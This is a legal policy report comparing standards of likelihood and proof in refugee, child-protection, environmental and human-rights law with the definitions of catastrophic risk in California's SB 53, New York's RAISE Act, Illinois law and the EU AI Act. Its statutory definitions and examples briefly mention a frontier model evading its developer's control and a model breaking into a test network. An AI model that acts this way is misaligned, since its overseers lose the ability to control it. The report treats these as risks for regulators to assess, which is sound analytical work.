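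Country evidence is most useful when it concerns people like the applicant. Under US asylum regulations, an applicant need not show that a persecutor would single her out if she belongs to a group of similar people and there is a pattern or practice of persecuting that group. Group evidence can also hurt a claim. The first official to hear Karanakaran's appeal relied on the many thousands of Tamils who, he said, were living safely in Colombo.

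An applicant's own past may be the best evidence. If a government has already tortured a man for his politics, it has shown that it knows about him and is willing and able to hurt him. Under US regulations revised in 2000, proof of past persecution creates a rebuttable presumption of a well-founded fear. The US government can rebut it by showing that circumstances have fundamentally changed, or that the applicant could reasonably live safely elsewhere in the home country. The EU AI Act uses the same legal device, basing its presumption on training computation.

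Full hearings are slow, so American law also has a quick screening interview for many people who arrive without permission. Under a 1996 statute, the officer asks whether there is a "significant possibility" that the person could establish eligibility for asylum at a full hearing. The officer doesn't have to decide whether persecution is likely. A low threshold makes sense here because failing someone with a good claim may send them back to danger, while passing someone with a weak claim leads to an extra hearing. But the interview helps only people who can get one. In January 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation barring asylum for people who crossed the southern border, and advocacy groups challenged it in court.

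Refugee status can also end through cessation. Under Article 1C(5) of the Convention, a person stops being a refugee when the circumstances that led to recognition no longer exist, so that they can no longer refuse their own country's protection. Lord Keith used this rule to support his reading of "well-founded". He reasoned that if officials must look at real conditions to decide whether the danger has passed, they should also do so to decide whether it existed. Under EU asylum law, the change must be significant and more than temporary, so a brief ceasefire shouldn't be enough to end someone's protection.

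### What to do with doubtful facts

An applicant's evidence may be incomplete or untrue. Someone who escaped at night seldom brings court records, and officials may be unable to check the story with the government accused of persecution. Officials therefore need a standard of proof for past events as well as a standard for how likely future harm must be.

In ordinary civil cases, a court treats a past event as certain if it probably happened and ignores it if it probably didn't. An English judge applied that approach to asylum in 1985, reasoning that a forecast must rest on facts proved on the balance of probabilities. A specially convened tribunal rejected the approach ten years later, because applicants would lose the benefit of any doubt about the facts before anyone assessed the risk. Canadian courts required applicants to prove, on the balance of probabilities, a serious possibility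 of persecution. One English tribunal found this combination of standards extremely difficult to interpret.

The Court of Appeal settled the point for England in Karanakaran. Lord Justice Brooke sorted evidence into four kinds: evidence the decision-maker is certain about, evidence that is probably true, evidence that deserves some credence but is not probably true, and evidence that deserves none. A civil court would disregard the third kind, but Brooke held that an asylum decision-maker should keep it and give it whatever weight it deserves.

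This approach did not lower the standard of proof for past events. Brooke said officials should not pretend to find facts "proved" when they thought them unlikely. He told them to exclude an event only if they had no real doubt that it did not happen, according to *MAH (Egypt) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023), a case summary from the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN). Sedley reached the same view with help from Australian judges, one of whom had advised decision-makers to return at the end to the question "What if I am wrong?"

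Suppose there is a 40% chance that the police in an applicant's country link him to a banned party. If they do, he has a 50% chance of being tortured on return, and if they don't, he is safe. His overall risk is 20%, but an official who ignores any claim that is less likely than not would put it at zero. The same method can also overstate the risk. If his story is 60% likely to be true and would put him at a 15% risk, the overall risk is 9%, but an official who treats the story as certain would put it at 15%. These examples show how much information the civil method discards, although Sedley thought this kind of assessment could not be scientifically precise, and real officials will rarely have such figures.

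Parliament restored part of that method in section 32 of the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, which splits the test into two steps for asylum claims made on or after 28 June 2022. The decision-maker first asks, on the balance of probabilities, whether the applicant has a relevant characteristic, such as a political opinion, or a persecutor attributes one to them, and whether the applicant really fears persecution because of it. If the answer to both is yes, the decision-maker then asks whether there is a "reasonable likelihood" of persecution and of inadequate protection. The man in the first example would probably fail at the first step, since it is only 40% likely that the police link him to the party.

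A case decided under the old law shows how the change may matter. MAH left Egypt at 14, after a court had sentenced his father to six years in prison. He feared that the authorities would treat him as a supporter of the Muslim Brotherhood, but he didn't know whether his father had belonged to it or had been arrested for that reason. A tribunal rejected his claim because he had not obtained more evidence. According to EIN, the Court of Appeal decided in 2023 that the tribunal had demanded too much, and repeated that even a 10% chance of persecution may be enough. Under section 32, MAH would first have had to show that the authorities probably attributed a political opinion to him. That would have been harder, though he might have managed it, since he had expert evidence and had seen some of the searches of his home.

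The new structure makes decisions easier for an appeal judge to check, because an official who must answer the questions separately has to state which facts she accepts. But she could state those findings without applying a higher standard to them. Section 32 covers only the Refugee Convention, so an applicant who fails its first step can still argue under Article 3 that removal would create a real risk of torture.

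### What carries over to AI law

None of these judgments or statutes concerns AI, and no source discussed here applies refugee law to frontier models. The comparison is this report's own and has no legal authority.

Diplock's reasoning applies best to AI, since it supports acting on a grave danger even when its probability is well below "more likely than not". Refugee law also shows that officials can apply a standard such as "real risk" without putting a number on it, although they will disagree about hard cases. Brooke's treatment of evidence should also be useful to a regulator assessing risk. If a worrying test result is only 40% likely to reflect what a model can really do, the regulator should still give it some weight and ask what would follow if it were right. Cessation suggests that when new evidence undermines a forecast, the duties based on it should be reviewed.

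The forecasts are less alike. An official considering a Tamil's claim in 1998 could look at what was happening to thousands of other Tamils, in a country that outsiders had studied for decades. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind these laws describe, so a regulator has no similar record to consult. Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates of extinction risk for much the same reason. The difference is one of degree, because asylum officials rarely find out what happened to the people they sent back and may never learn how accurate their forecasts were.

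Refugee law protects an identified person who asks for help and describes the danger. That person usually has little evidence, so there is good reason to treat gaps in their account generously. Most of the possible victims of an AI catastrophe cannot be identified in advance and do not know they are at risk. The developer holds the best evidence and may prefer that the regulator find no danger. A developer that could have run a test and chose not to has a much weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt than a refugee who fled without papers.

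Refugee law and AI rules also differ in who bears the burden of a mistake. When a state shelters someone who would have been safe, the burden is spread across a whole society, but a wrongful refusal harms the applicant. An unnecessary duty on AI first burdens a particular company and its customers, while the lack of a needed one may harm a very large number of strangers.

For these reasons, a legislature shouldn't simply copy the one-in-ten figure into an AI statute. In refugee law, the precaution is refusing to return someone to a country, which removes nearly all of the danger that person would have faced there. Nobody knows how much of the danger from a frontier model a safety framework or an audit removes. Under the earlier decision rule, a less effective precaution requires a higher probability of harm, but a large enough feared loss can lower the required probability well below Stevens's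 one in ten.

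## How child protection, environmental and human rights law judge future harm

When a court takes a child from parents who would have done no harm, it seriously harms that family, and much of the harm falls on the child. The burden of wrongly granting asylum, by comparison, is spread across society. English judges therefore had to decide how far a court may rely on a forecast when acting on a mistaken one does such harm. They accept a fairly low likelihood of future harm, as refugee law does, but are much stricter than refugee law about proof of the facts behind the forecast.

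### Taking a child into care

Under section 31 of the Children Act 1989 (*Part IV Care and Supervision*), a local authority in England or Wales can ask a court to place a child in its care. The court may agree only if the child "is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm" because of inadequate care or because the child is beyond parental control. Harm includes ill-treatment and damage to health or development, including damage from seeing someone else ill-treated. Even if the child meets this test, the court must consider what would be best for the child and may make no order.

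Parliament didn't say how probable harm has to be before it is "likely". The House of Lords decided that in *In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1996), a case about four sisters. At 15, the eldest told the police that her mother's partner had abused her since she was seven or eight. A jury quickly acquitted him of rape, but the local council still asked for care orders for the three younger girls, who were 13, 8 and 2, relying entirely on the alleged abuse of their sister. The judge was "more than a little suspicious" of the man and thought there was a real possibility that the eldest girl was telling the truth, but he refused the orders because he could not find that she was.

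All five judges in the House of Lords agreed that "likely" did not mean "more likely than not". Lord Nicholls held that harm is likely if there is a real possibility of it, one that "cannot sensibly be ignored" given how grave the harm would be. He compared this to asking whether rain is likely before a moorland walk, when the walker wants to know about any serious risk of rain, even if it will probably stay dry. Nicholls reasoned that a child may need protection just as much when the risk is below 50% as when it is above.

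The likelihood needed to justify action therefore depends on the harm feared. In the UK Supreme Court's *Re S-B (Children)* (2009), Lady Hale gave the example that a smaller chance of harm justifies immediate action if the child may be killed than if the child may miss school.

### Why suspicion was not enough

The judges in Re H split three to two over what a council must prove about the facts behind a forecast of harm. Nicholls, for the majority, held that the council had to prove those facts on the balance of probabilities, or as more likely than not, before a court could ask whether they created a real possibility of future harm. The council's forecast that the younger girls were in danger depended on its claim that the man had abused their sister. It had not proved that claim, so the court had no basis for accepting the forecast.

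Nicholls gave three main reasons:

- Parliament used weaker words for earlier and more temporary steps. A council must investigate when it has "reasonable cause to suspect" harm, and a court can make an emergency order on "reasonable cause to believe". For a full care order, the court must be "satisfied".
- An unproved allegation cannot show that a child is already suffering harm. It would be odd if the same allegation, on the same evidence, could show that a child was likely to suffer it.
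- Once someone had made a credible accusation, parents would in effect have to disprove it.

He did not require proof of past abuse in every case. A family's history, threats, a child's abnormal behaviour and a parent's poor response to a complaint can all support a forecast of harm once the council proves them, and minor facts can support one when taken together.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson illustrated his dissent with an example from the Second World War. In 1940, the people responsible for air-raid warnings receive five unconfirmed reports of approaching aircraft. They cannot say that any one report is probably of an enemy bomber, but they know that five reports came in, and from that they can conclude that a raid is a real possibility and sound the alarm. He thought the judge in Re H was in a similar position. The abuse had not been proven, but it had been proven that the girl's story was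 consistent and detailed, that the man had lied about never being alone with the children, and that one of her sisters had described inappropriate behaviour.

Browne-Wilkinson also warned that abuse is notoriously hard to prove because often only the child and the abuser know about it. On the majority's reasoning, a court could not have protected even the eldest girl, although a judge thought she might well have been raped. Lord Lloyd, the other dissenter, wanted courts to ask only whether all the evidence together showed a real possibility of serious harm.

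The dissenters were right about how risk works. Suppose each of the five aircraft reports has a 10% chance of being correct, and the reports are independent. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, even though no single report is close to proven. A rule that treats each report as having zero chance of being correct would miss most of the danger.

But a needless care order may separate a child from its parents, which is much worse than the uncomfortable night in a shelter that follows a needless air-raid warning. The majority's rule is easier to defend as a limit on state power than as a way of estimating danger. Nicholls described it in much the same way, saying that the need for proof protects parents, alongside a low likelihood standard that protects children.

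Four years later, in Karanakaran, the Court of Appeal took nearly the opposite approach to asylum claims. It told officials to give some weight to credible evidence even if they could not conclude that it was probably true. Both rules can be right if the treatment of doubtful evidence depends on who would be harmed by a mistake.

### What later judges settled

The House of Lords reconsidered the rule in 2008, in *In re B (Children)*. The facts were similar, except that the trial judge could not decide whether a stepfather had abused a 16-year-old girl. The younger children's representative asked the judges to accept a "real possibility" of past abuse as enough, and they unanimously refused. Lord Hoffmann said that the only values in court fact-finding are 0 and 1. If the side with the burden of proof fails to prove that something happened, the court proceeds as though it did not happen.

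The judges also corrected a common misreading of Re H. Nicholls had observed that serious misconduct is usually rarer than minor misconduct, so a court may need stronger evidence to believe an accusation of it. Some lawyers and judges took this to mean that graver accusations needed a higher standard of proof, which would have made the worst abuse the hardest to prevent. Lady Hale said "loud and clear" that the standard was the simple balance of probabilities, however serious the allegation or its consequences, as Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reported. Hoffmann added that serious misconduct is not always improbable. If one of two people must have assaulted a child, it makes no sense to start by assuming that neither is likely to have done it.

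The UK Supreme Court considered a harder version of the problem in *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013). A three-week-old baby had died in 2004 with multiple broken ribs. A judge found that either the mother or her partner had caused the injuries, but did not decide which. The mother later formed a new family with another man, and Stockton-on-Tees council sought care orders for three children in that household, relying only on the possibility that she had injured the baby.

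All seven judges rejected the council's case. Hale wrote that the past can be a guide to the future only if someone has proved what happened. But the council had deliberately left out some of its best evidence to get a ruling on the legal point. The earlier judge had also found that the mother failed to protect the baby, kept her away from health professionals and colluded with her partner to hide the truth. Hale called cases that rest only on an unidentified attacker "vanishingly rare".

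The judges disagreed about whether such a possibility could count alongside other evidence. Lord Hope thought it could add to the case against a parent, though it could never be enough alone. Lord Wilson, with Lord Sumption's support, replied that if it had no weight alone, combining it with other evidence could not give it any. Hope's view is closer to how evidence usually works, as the five aircraft reports suggest, but Wilson feared that this approach would gradually lead courts to rely on suspicion again.

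Hope also described what can happen without a strict rule. In Ayrshire, the authorities removed eight children from three families on inadequate evidence. Setting the orders aside took several years, and reuniting the families then took many months of careful work. Lord Reed, writing for himself and two others, saw the attraction of the 1996 dissents but thought it too late to reopen the question.

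The low likelihood standard also has limits. In Re A, a case summarised in the New Law Journal's *Family law* (2009), the Court of Appeal stressed that there must be a real possibility of harm. The harm must also be significant, so a council cannot make up for a trivial harm by showing that it is very likely.

### Lead in petrol

Twenty years before Re H, American judges had also weighed the probability of harm against its severity, but with a much looser rule about proving the facts. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol under the Clean Air Act, which allowed it to restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that these words required proof of actual harm. In Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order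 by five votes to four.

Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a person can be in danger without ever being hurt. He said that danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm and a large chance of lesser harm could both endanger the public. This is close to the p × L in the decision rule for precautions, although Wright did not state it as a formula. The EPA itself had read "will endanger" as requiring a significant risk, so a remote possibility of harm would not have been enough.

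Wright also held that the EPA could rely on suspected connections, trends, and projections from imperfect data, including early results that scientists would not yet call facts. Nicholls would have excluded much of this from a care case. Wright reasoned that regulators working at the edge of scientific knowledge cannot prevent harm if they wait for certainty. The dissenters objected that people also took in lead from food, water and paint, and that the EPA had not shown that lead from cars was doing significant harm.

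The difference is again partly due to the consequences of a mistake. If the EPA was wrong about lead, refiners had spent money unnecessarily and motorists had paid more for fuel. The EPA was also making a general rule about a whole population, and it could revise that rule as the science improved. A judge in a care case decides what one identified adult did, and the family may never recover from an error.

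Congress endorsed the precautionary approach in 1977. It replaced "will endanger" with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" and used the new phrase in several parts of the Clean Air Act, including the section on vehicle emissions.

### Benzene and the need for a floor

The U.S. Supreme Court considered how small a risk could justify regulation in Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute (1980), known as the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace exposure limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one, although it had little direct evidence of harm at ten. Its policy was to assume that no level of a cancer-causing substance was safe and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

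Five justices struck the limit down, but only four of them agreed on the main reasoning. Justice Stevens, writing for those four, said that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" at the existing limit. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene as significant.

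These figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to choose a point between them. The water figure is the risk from a single drink, while the vapour figure is the risk from regular exposure. If 200 million people each took one such drink a day, they would take 73 billion a year, and about 73 people would die. A minimum probability therefore needs a unit, such as the risk per exposure, per person or per year, before anyone can apply it.

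Stevens's treatment of proof is more useful to a drafter. OSHA had to show that it was more likely than not that a significant risk existed. "More likely than not" is the standard of proof, while "significant risk" sets how likely the harm must be, which can be far below 50%. OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could choose cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported.

Justice Marshall, in dissent, argued that Stevens had invented a requirement that Congress never wrote. He pointed out that when scientists cannot measure a risk, requiring proof that it is significant leaves workers exposed while the research continues. His concern was reasonable, since OSHA did not adopt a limit of one part per million again until 1987, this time with a risk assessment, and workers waited nine years after its first attempt for the same limit. But the earlier policy would have let OSHA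 impose the strictest feasible limit on any suspected carcinogen without asking whether the remaining danger was large or negligible.

### A forecast that the next government withdrew

In 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court held in Massachusetts v. EPA that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA therefore had to decide whether they endangered the public or give a reason grounded in the statute for not deciding. In its endangerment finding of December 2009, the agency applied the 1977 wording and concluded that six greenhouse gases threatened the health and welfare of current and future generations, and that emissions from new vehicles contributed to the danger.

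Once the EPA had made the finding, which imposed no limits itself, the Act required the agency to set emission standards for new vehicles. Industry groups and several states challenged the finding, partly because the EPA had not said how much risk or harm amounted to endangerment. The appeals court in Washington upheld it in 2012, ruling that the EPA did not need to set a numerical threshold.

In February 2026 the EPA rescinded the finding and repealed the vehicle greenhouse gas standards that depended on it. It relied mainly on a new reading of its powers, concluding that Congress had not authorised it to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change. Health and environmental groups challenged the decision in the same appeals court. The dispute is therefore largely about what Congress authorised, and much less about whether the 2009 forecast was right.

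This history shows the risk of a trigger that depends on an official's judgment. The finding survived a major court challenge and lasted more than sixteen years, but a new administration was able to withdraw it without asking Congress to change the law, and the duties based on it ended too. California's legislators put their computation threshold in the statute, so a governor could not remove it alone.

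### Deaths that the police might have prevented

In European human rights law, by contrast, judges usually look back after a death and ask whether the authorities should have foreseen it. Osman v. United Kingdom (1998) concerned a London teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in 1988 shot and wounded him and killed his father. The family said the police had ignored a long series of warnings.

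The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life sometimes requires the police to protect a person from someone else's crimes. The police violate that right if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it. An authority therefore cannot escape responsibility by failing to look for the risk. The British government had argued that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should violate the right, but the judges rejected this standard as too rigid.

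The Osmans still lost on this point. The judges could not identify a moment when the police should have known that the family's lives were in immediate danger, and they accepted that the police also had to respect the teacher's rights. Warning signs that look obvious after a killing may have been much less clear at the time.

The word "immediate" fits poorly with violence that builds up over months, a problem the court addressed in Kurt v. Austria (2021). In May 2012, an Austrian woman told the police that her husband had raped her and threatened to kill her and their children. The police barred him from the family home. Three days later, he went to their son's school and fatally shot the boy.

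The judges held that when authorities decide whether a risk is "immediate", they must consider that domestic violence often comes in repeated and worsening cycles. A risk can be immediate even if nobody can say when the next attack will come. Police must also assess the danger themselves and seek out information, because a frightened victim may play the danger down. However, the judges found by ten votes to seven that Austria had not violated the right to life. The majority thought the police could not have foreseen an attack on the boy at school, while the dissenters thought a proper assessment would have considered the children's safety separately.

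Kurt is relevant to AI because the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act also requires an "imminent" risk. If that means a catastrophe expected within days, a regulator may never be able to use the power in time. A regulator who read the word as the judges in Kurt read "immediate" could act on a worsening pattern of incidents without predicting when a catastrophe would happen.

### Two lessons for drafting

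The table compares these standards with the one from refugee law.

| Standard | Likelihood required | How the facts are proved | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee law: "well-founded fear" | Can be well below 50%; 10% may be enough | Varies; English judges kept doubtful evidence and weighed it | Officials, then judges | Protection from return in Britain; eligibility for asylum in the US |
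| Children Act 1989: "likely to suffer" significant harm | A real possibility; lower for graver harm | Balance of probabilities | A court | The court may make a care or supervision order |
| Clean Air Act: "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" | No fixed figure; lower for graver harm | Expert judgment, including from incomplete data | The EPA, subject to review by judges | Emission standards |
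| Workplace safety law after Benzene: "significant risk" | Between one in a billion and one in a thousand in Stevens's examples | Substantial evidence that a significant risk more likely than not exists | OSHA, subject to review by judges | Exposure limits |
| Right to life: "real and immediate risk" | A real risk to an identified person | What the authorities knew or ought to have known | Police at the time, judges afterwards | Reasonable protective steps |

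One lesson is to separate proving facts from predicting harm. Whether a model broke into a test network, or whether somebody stole its weights, is a question of fact, and both the developer and the regulator can bring evidence on it. Whether such facts add up to a serious chance of catastrophe is a prediction. A statute that tells a regulator only to "show a catastrophic risk" leaves unclear whether the catastrophe must be probable or whether the regulator need only be fairly sure that a small risk exists. Lawyers argued over a similar confusion in child protection for more than a decade after Re H, although Lord Nicholls had tried to be clear. It would be much easier to settle the point in the statute itself.

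The drafter must then choose a standard of proof for the facts. The looser approach in Ethyl suits duties that cost money and are easy to reverse. Something closer to Re H suits an order that could destroy a company, but if only proven facts count, developers have a reason not to run tests that would establish them. Lord Nicholls's list of relevant facts in Re H partly addresses this problem, because it includes a parent's omissions and unsatisfactory responses to complaints. A developer's failure to run a standard test is likewise a fact that is easy to prove.

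The other lesson is that a rule should require a lower likelihood of harm when the harm is more severe, but still set a minimum likelihood. The Children Act and the Clean Air Act both work this way, and the approach is sensible for harms that range from an expensive cyberattack to an epidemic. Without a minimum, a large enough imagined loss would justify any duty, which is the fanaticism that worried Phillips-Robins. The minimum can be a number or a phrase such as "a real possibility".

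## Writing the feared harm and its likelihood into an AI statute

American legislators have so far described the required likelihood in words, without setting a percentage. In California, New York and Illinois, a risk can count as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material".

Computation determines which models SB 53 covers. The definition of catastrophic risk determines which employee warnings the law protects and what a large developer must assess and write about, so a developer that reads the definition narrowly has less to do.

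### California's definition, phrase by phrase

In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

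- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be one of several serious crimes if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The developer's work includes storing the model as well as developing, using and releasing it. If thieves could copy the weights from a poorly guarded server and use the model to help build a weapon, that danger counts even if the developer never meant to release the model.

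The model doesn't have to be the main cause of the harm. If a model helps a terrorist make and release a nerve agent, the terrorist is the main cause, but the model has still contributed. California's legislators did not define "materially", so it is unclear how much the model must contribute. In Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois (1997), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a cause can be a "substantial factor" in an injury if its contribution was more than negligible or theoretical. A judge might apply that low standard to SB 53, although the legislators chose a different word.

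Summaries of the Act can misstate its threshold. The law firm Goodwin describes a risk that a developer's use of a model "could cause" the harm, but the Act's wording is "will materially contribute to". "Cause" is narrower than "materially contribute to", while "could" is looser than "will". The looser word matters because many capable models could conceivably help to kill 51 people, and the Act's threshold depends on how likely a model is to do so.

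Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so on a natural reading 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet the threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, mentions only "more than 50 deaths" in its synopsis. That wording would wrongly exclude an attack that blinded 300 people and killed nobody.

Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen digital money probably counts, but a fall in the value of company shares does not. Lost income is harder to classify, because a cyberattack that closed a port for two weeks might cost businesses billions in missed sales without damaging or taking anything they own.

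Legislators also excluded some risks that would otherwise qualify, and the committee's analysis lists these exclusions among the changes they made to answer the bill's opponents. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from somewhere other than a foundation model, meaning a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that the information was already available. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model collects facts from forty scientific papers, corrects the mistakes and puts the steps in order. The finished instructions may be what a weapon-maker lacked, and they arguably weren't public even though every fact in them was.

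The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which removes a good deal of military use. Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion seems redundant, because such harm would not meet the definition anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter contains a second version of the definition. The wording is nearly the same, but it applies to any foundation model, so the chapter can protect an employee of a frontier developer who warns about a model below the computation threshold. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the catastrophic risk creates a "specific and substantial danger". Legislators did not explain how a substantial danger differs from a material risk.

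### How likely is "foreseeable and material"?

In negligence law, a foreseeable event can be quite unlikely, although in everyday speech the word describes something people expect. Charles Bigbee was in a telephone booth in a Californian car park when a car left the road and hit it. He saw the car coming but said that the door jammed. In Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph (1983), the California Supreme Court let his claim go forward. It explained that an event is foreseeable if it is likely enough that a reasonably thoughtful person would take it into account, and that it need not be more probable than not.

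An event can also be foreseeable but too unlikely to require precautions. In the English case Bolton v Stone (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside a cricket ground. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords accepted that the club could foresee this happening again, but held that the risk was small enough for a reasonable club to disregard.

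If "foreseeable" has its usual legal meaning in SB 53, it mainly excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably have thought of. The statute then relies on "material" to separate the risks that matter from those that don't, but that word has no settled meaning in this setting.

American securities law suggests one way to interpret "material". In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that whether merger talks are material to a company's investors depends on both the probability of the merger and its importance to the company. Under that test, a 1% chance of an epidemic could be material even if a 1% chance of a much smaller disaster was not. SB 53's findings give this reading some support because they refer to developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

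A developer could argue for a higher bar. A separate Illinois bill defined "critical risk" as a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk". Legislators in all three states chose a different word, although "non-trivial" would have covered every risk above the trivial.

The Bigbee test is very close to Lord Nicholls's "real possibility" test in child protection, and refugee law's "reasonable possibility" probably sets a similar threshold. Immigration officials and judges have applied the refugee standard to a great many people, so a lawyer can look up how similar claims fared. SB 53 is too new to have such a record, and decisions on what "material" means may come slowly, because only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties and a developer is not liable for a misleading statement about risk if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

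California's annual review of the Act's definitions won't necessarily help, because it doesn't have to cover "catastrophic risk." New York may be able to move faster. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the state's amended law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office might explain what "material" means.

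### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's amended law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text.

The bill New York's legislature first passed banned releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Under the New York State Senate's original text, a developer was responsible for harm that another person used the model to cause only if, among other conditions, the misuse was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This phrase awkwardly combines two standards, since a foreseeable event can be improbable.

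The March 2026 amendments considerably weakened New York's law by removing the ban. But they also broadened its definition of the harm by removing the "probable consequence" condition, lowering the casualty figure and adding loss of control.

The EU AI Act is much broader. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so harm that has already begun also counts.

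The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Maldonado describes it as narrowing systemic risk to four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But a voluntary code cannot amend the Act, so fundamental rights remain part of the legal definition.

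| | California, New York and Illinois | New York's first version | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Systemic risk |
| Likelihood | "Foreseeable and material risk" | "Unreasonable risk", in the ban on release | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects |
| Smallest harm covered | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | "Significant impact" on the EU market, with no figure |
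| Link to the model | Developer's work "will materially contribute" | "Caused or materially enabled", with extra conditions for human misuse | Risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities |
| Routes to harm | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, loss of control | Weapons, unsupervised crimes | No list in the definition; four risks in the Code of Practice |
| Single incident | Required | Not mentioned | Not required |
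| Percentage | None | None | None |

### A 2% chance of 200 deaths

Suppose a developer's assessors conclude that releasing a new model would add 2 percentage points to the annual chance that somebody makes a chemical weapon and kills 200 people with it. Real assessors would rarely be so precise.

Much of California's definition is easy to apply. The figure of 200 exceeds the threshold of 50, the attack is a single incident, and chemical weapons are on the list. The risk is hard to call unforeseeable, since the assessors have foreseen it. But the model's help must be "expert-level", which the Act doesn't define. A model with the knowledge of a good chemistry student, available day and night for months, might give the attackers all the help they needed and still fall short of that level. The exclusion for public information shouldn't matter here, because a model that only repeated a public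 manual would be unlikely to add 2%.

The result then depends on whether 2% is "material", which depends on how the reader measures it. If the model stays in use for ten years and nothing else changes, the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. But a 2% chance of 200 deaths is an average of four deaths a year. Across California's 39 million people, that is an annual risk of about one in ten million per person, far below Justice Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example in the Benzene case. SB 53 sets neither a period for measuring the risk nor a standard of proof for the 2% estimate, and it does not settle whether to count the risk per model or per person.

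A 2% chance over one year is well below the one in ten that Stevens mentioned in refugee law. Lord Nicholls's test would probably cover it, since few people could sensibly ignore a one-in-fifty chance of 200 deaths, and a judge who followed Basic v. Levinson would probably count it too. SB 53 is better read as covering it, but a developer whose own threshold for "material" was above 2% would not clearly be breaking the law.

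The answer changes if the attackers use a different method. Suppose criminals direct the model step by step in a cyberattack on hospitals, with the same 2% chance and the same 200 deaths. California's list doesn't cover the attack because the criminals oversee it, so the model poses no catastrophic risk under the statute by that route. The list also omits truck bombs.

New York's amended law and the Illinois statute lead to the same results as California's. Under the first version of New York's law, the developer of the chemical-weapon model could have argued that an attack with a 2% chance of happening was not a "probable consequence" of anything it did.

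The California Legislature's vetoed *SB 1047* used "unreasonable risk" as its test for release, and "unreasonable" lets a developer cite the model's benefits. If the same model might speed up treatment for a disease that kills thousands, its developer could argue that a 2% risk is reasonable. "Material" seems to exclude that argument, because a model's usefulness doesn't make the risk any smaller.

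In Europe, lawyers could dispute whether 200 deaths in one city are a "significant impact" on the EU market, or an effect that spreads at scale. The case for counting them is strong, since the Act's preamble lists making weapons easier to develop as an example of systemic risk. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice would find it harder to argue otherwise, because the Code lists chemical incidents. The Code also lists cyberattacks, so the hospital attack that California leaves out would probably count.

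### Numbers or open words

Writing a percentage into the statute, such as 1% a year, would settle what "material" means, but it would require estimating a probability that nobody can measure well. Two competent teams might estimate 0.3% and 4% for the same model, and a company that wants to release it has reason to prefer the team with the lower figure. The drafter would also have to specify a period and a baseline, and decide how to treat an estimated range that includes 1%.

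An open word such as "material" also lets each developer apply its own meaning without disclosing it, so two companies could both report no catastrophic risk when one means "below 0.01%" and the other means "below 5%". SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but not the likelihood at which it considers a risk material. A sensible compromise would be to keep the word and require developers to publish the figure or range they apply to it, with their reasons. Legislators could also state in the statute that a risk can be material even when the harm is less likely than not, a point judges elsewhere had to work out.

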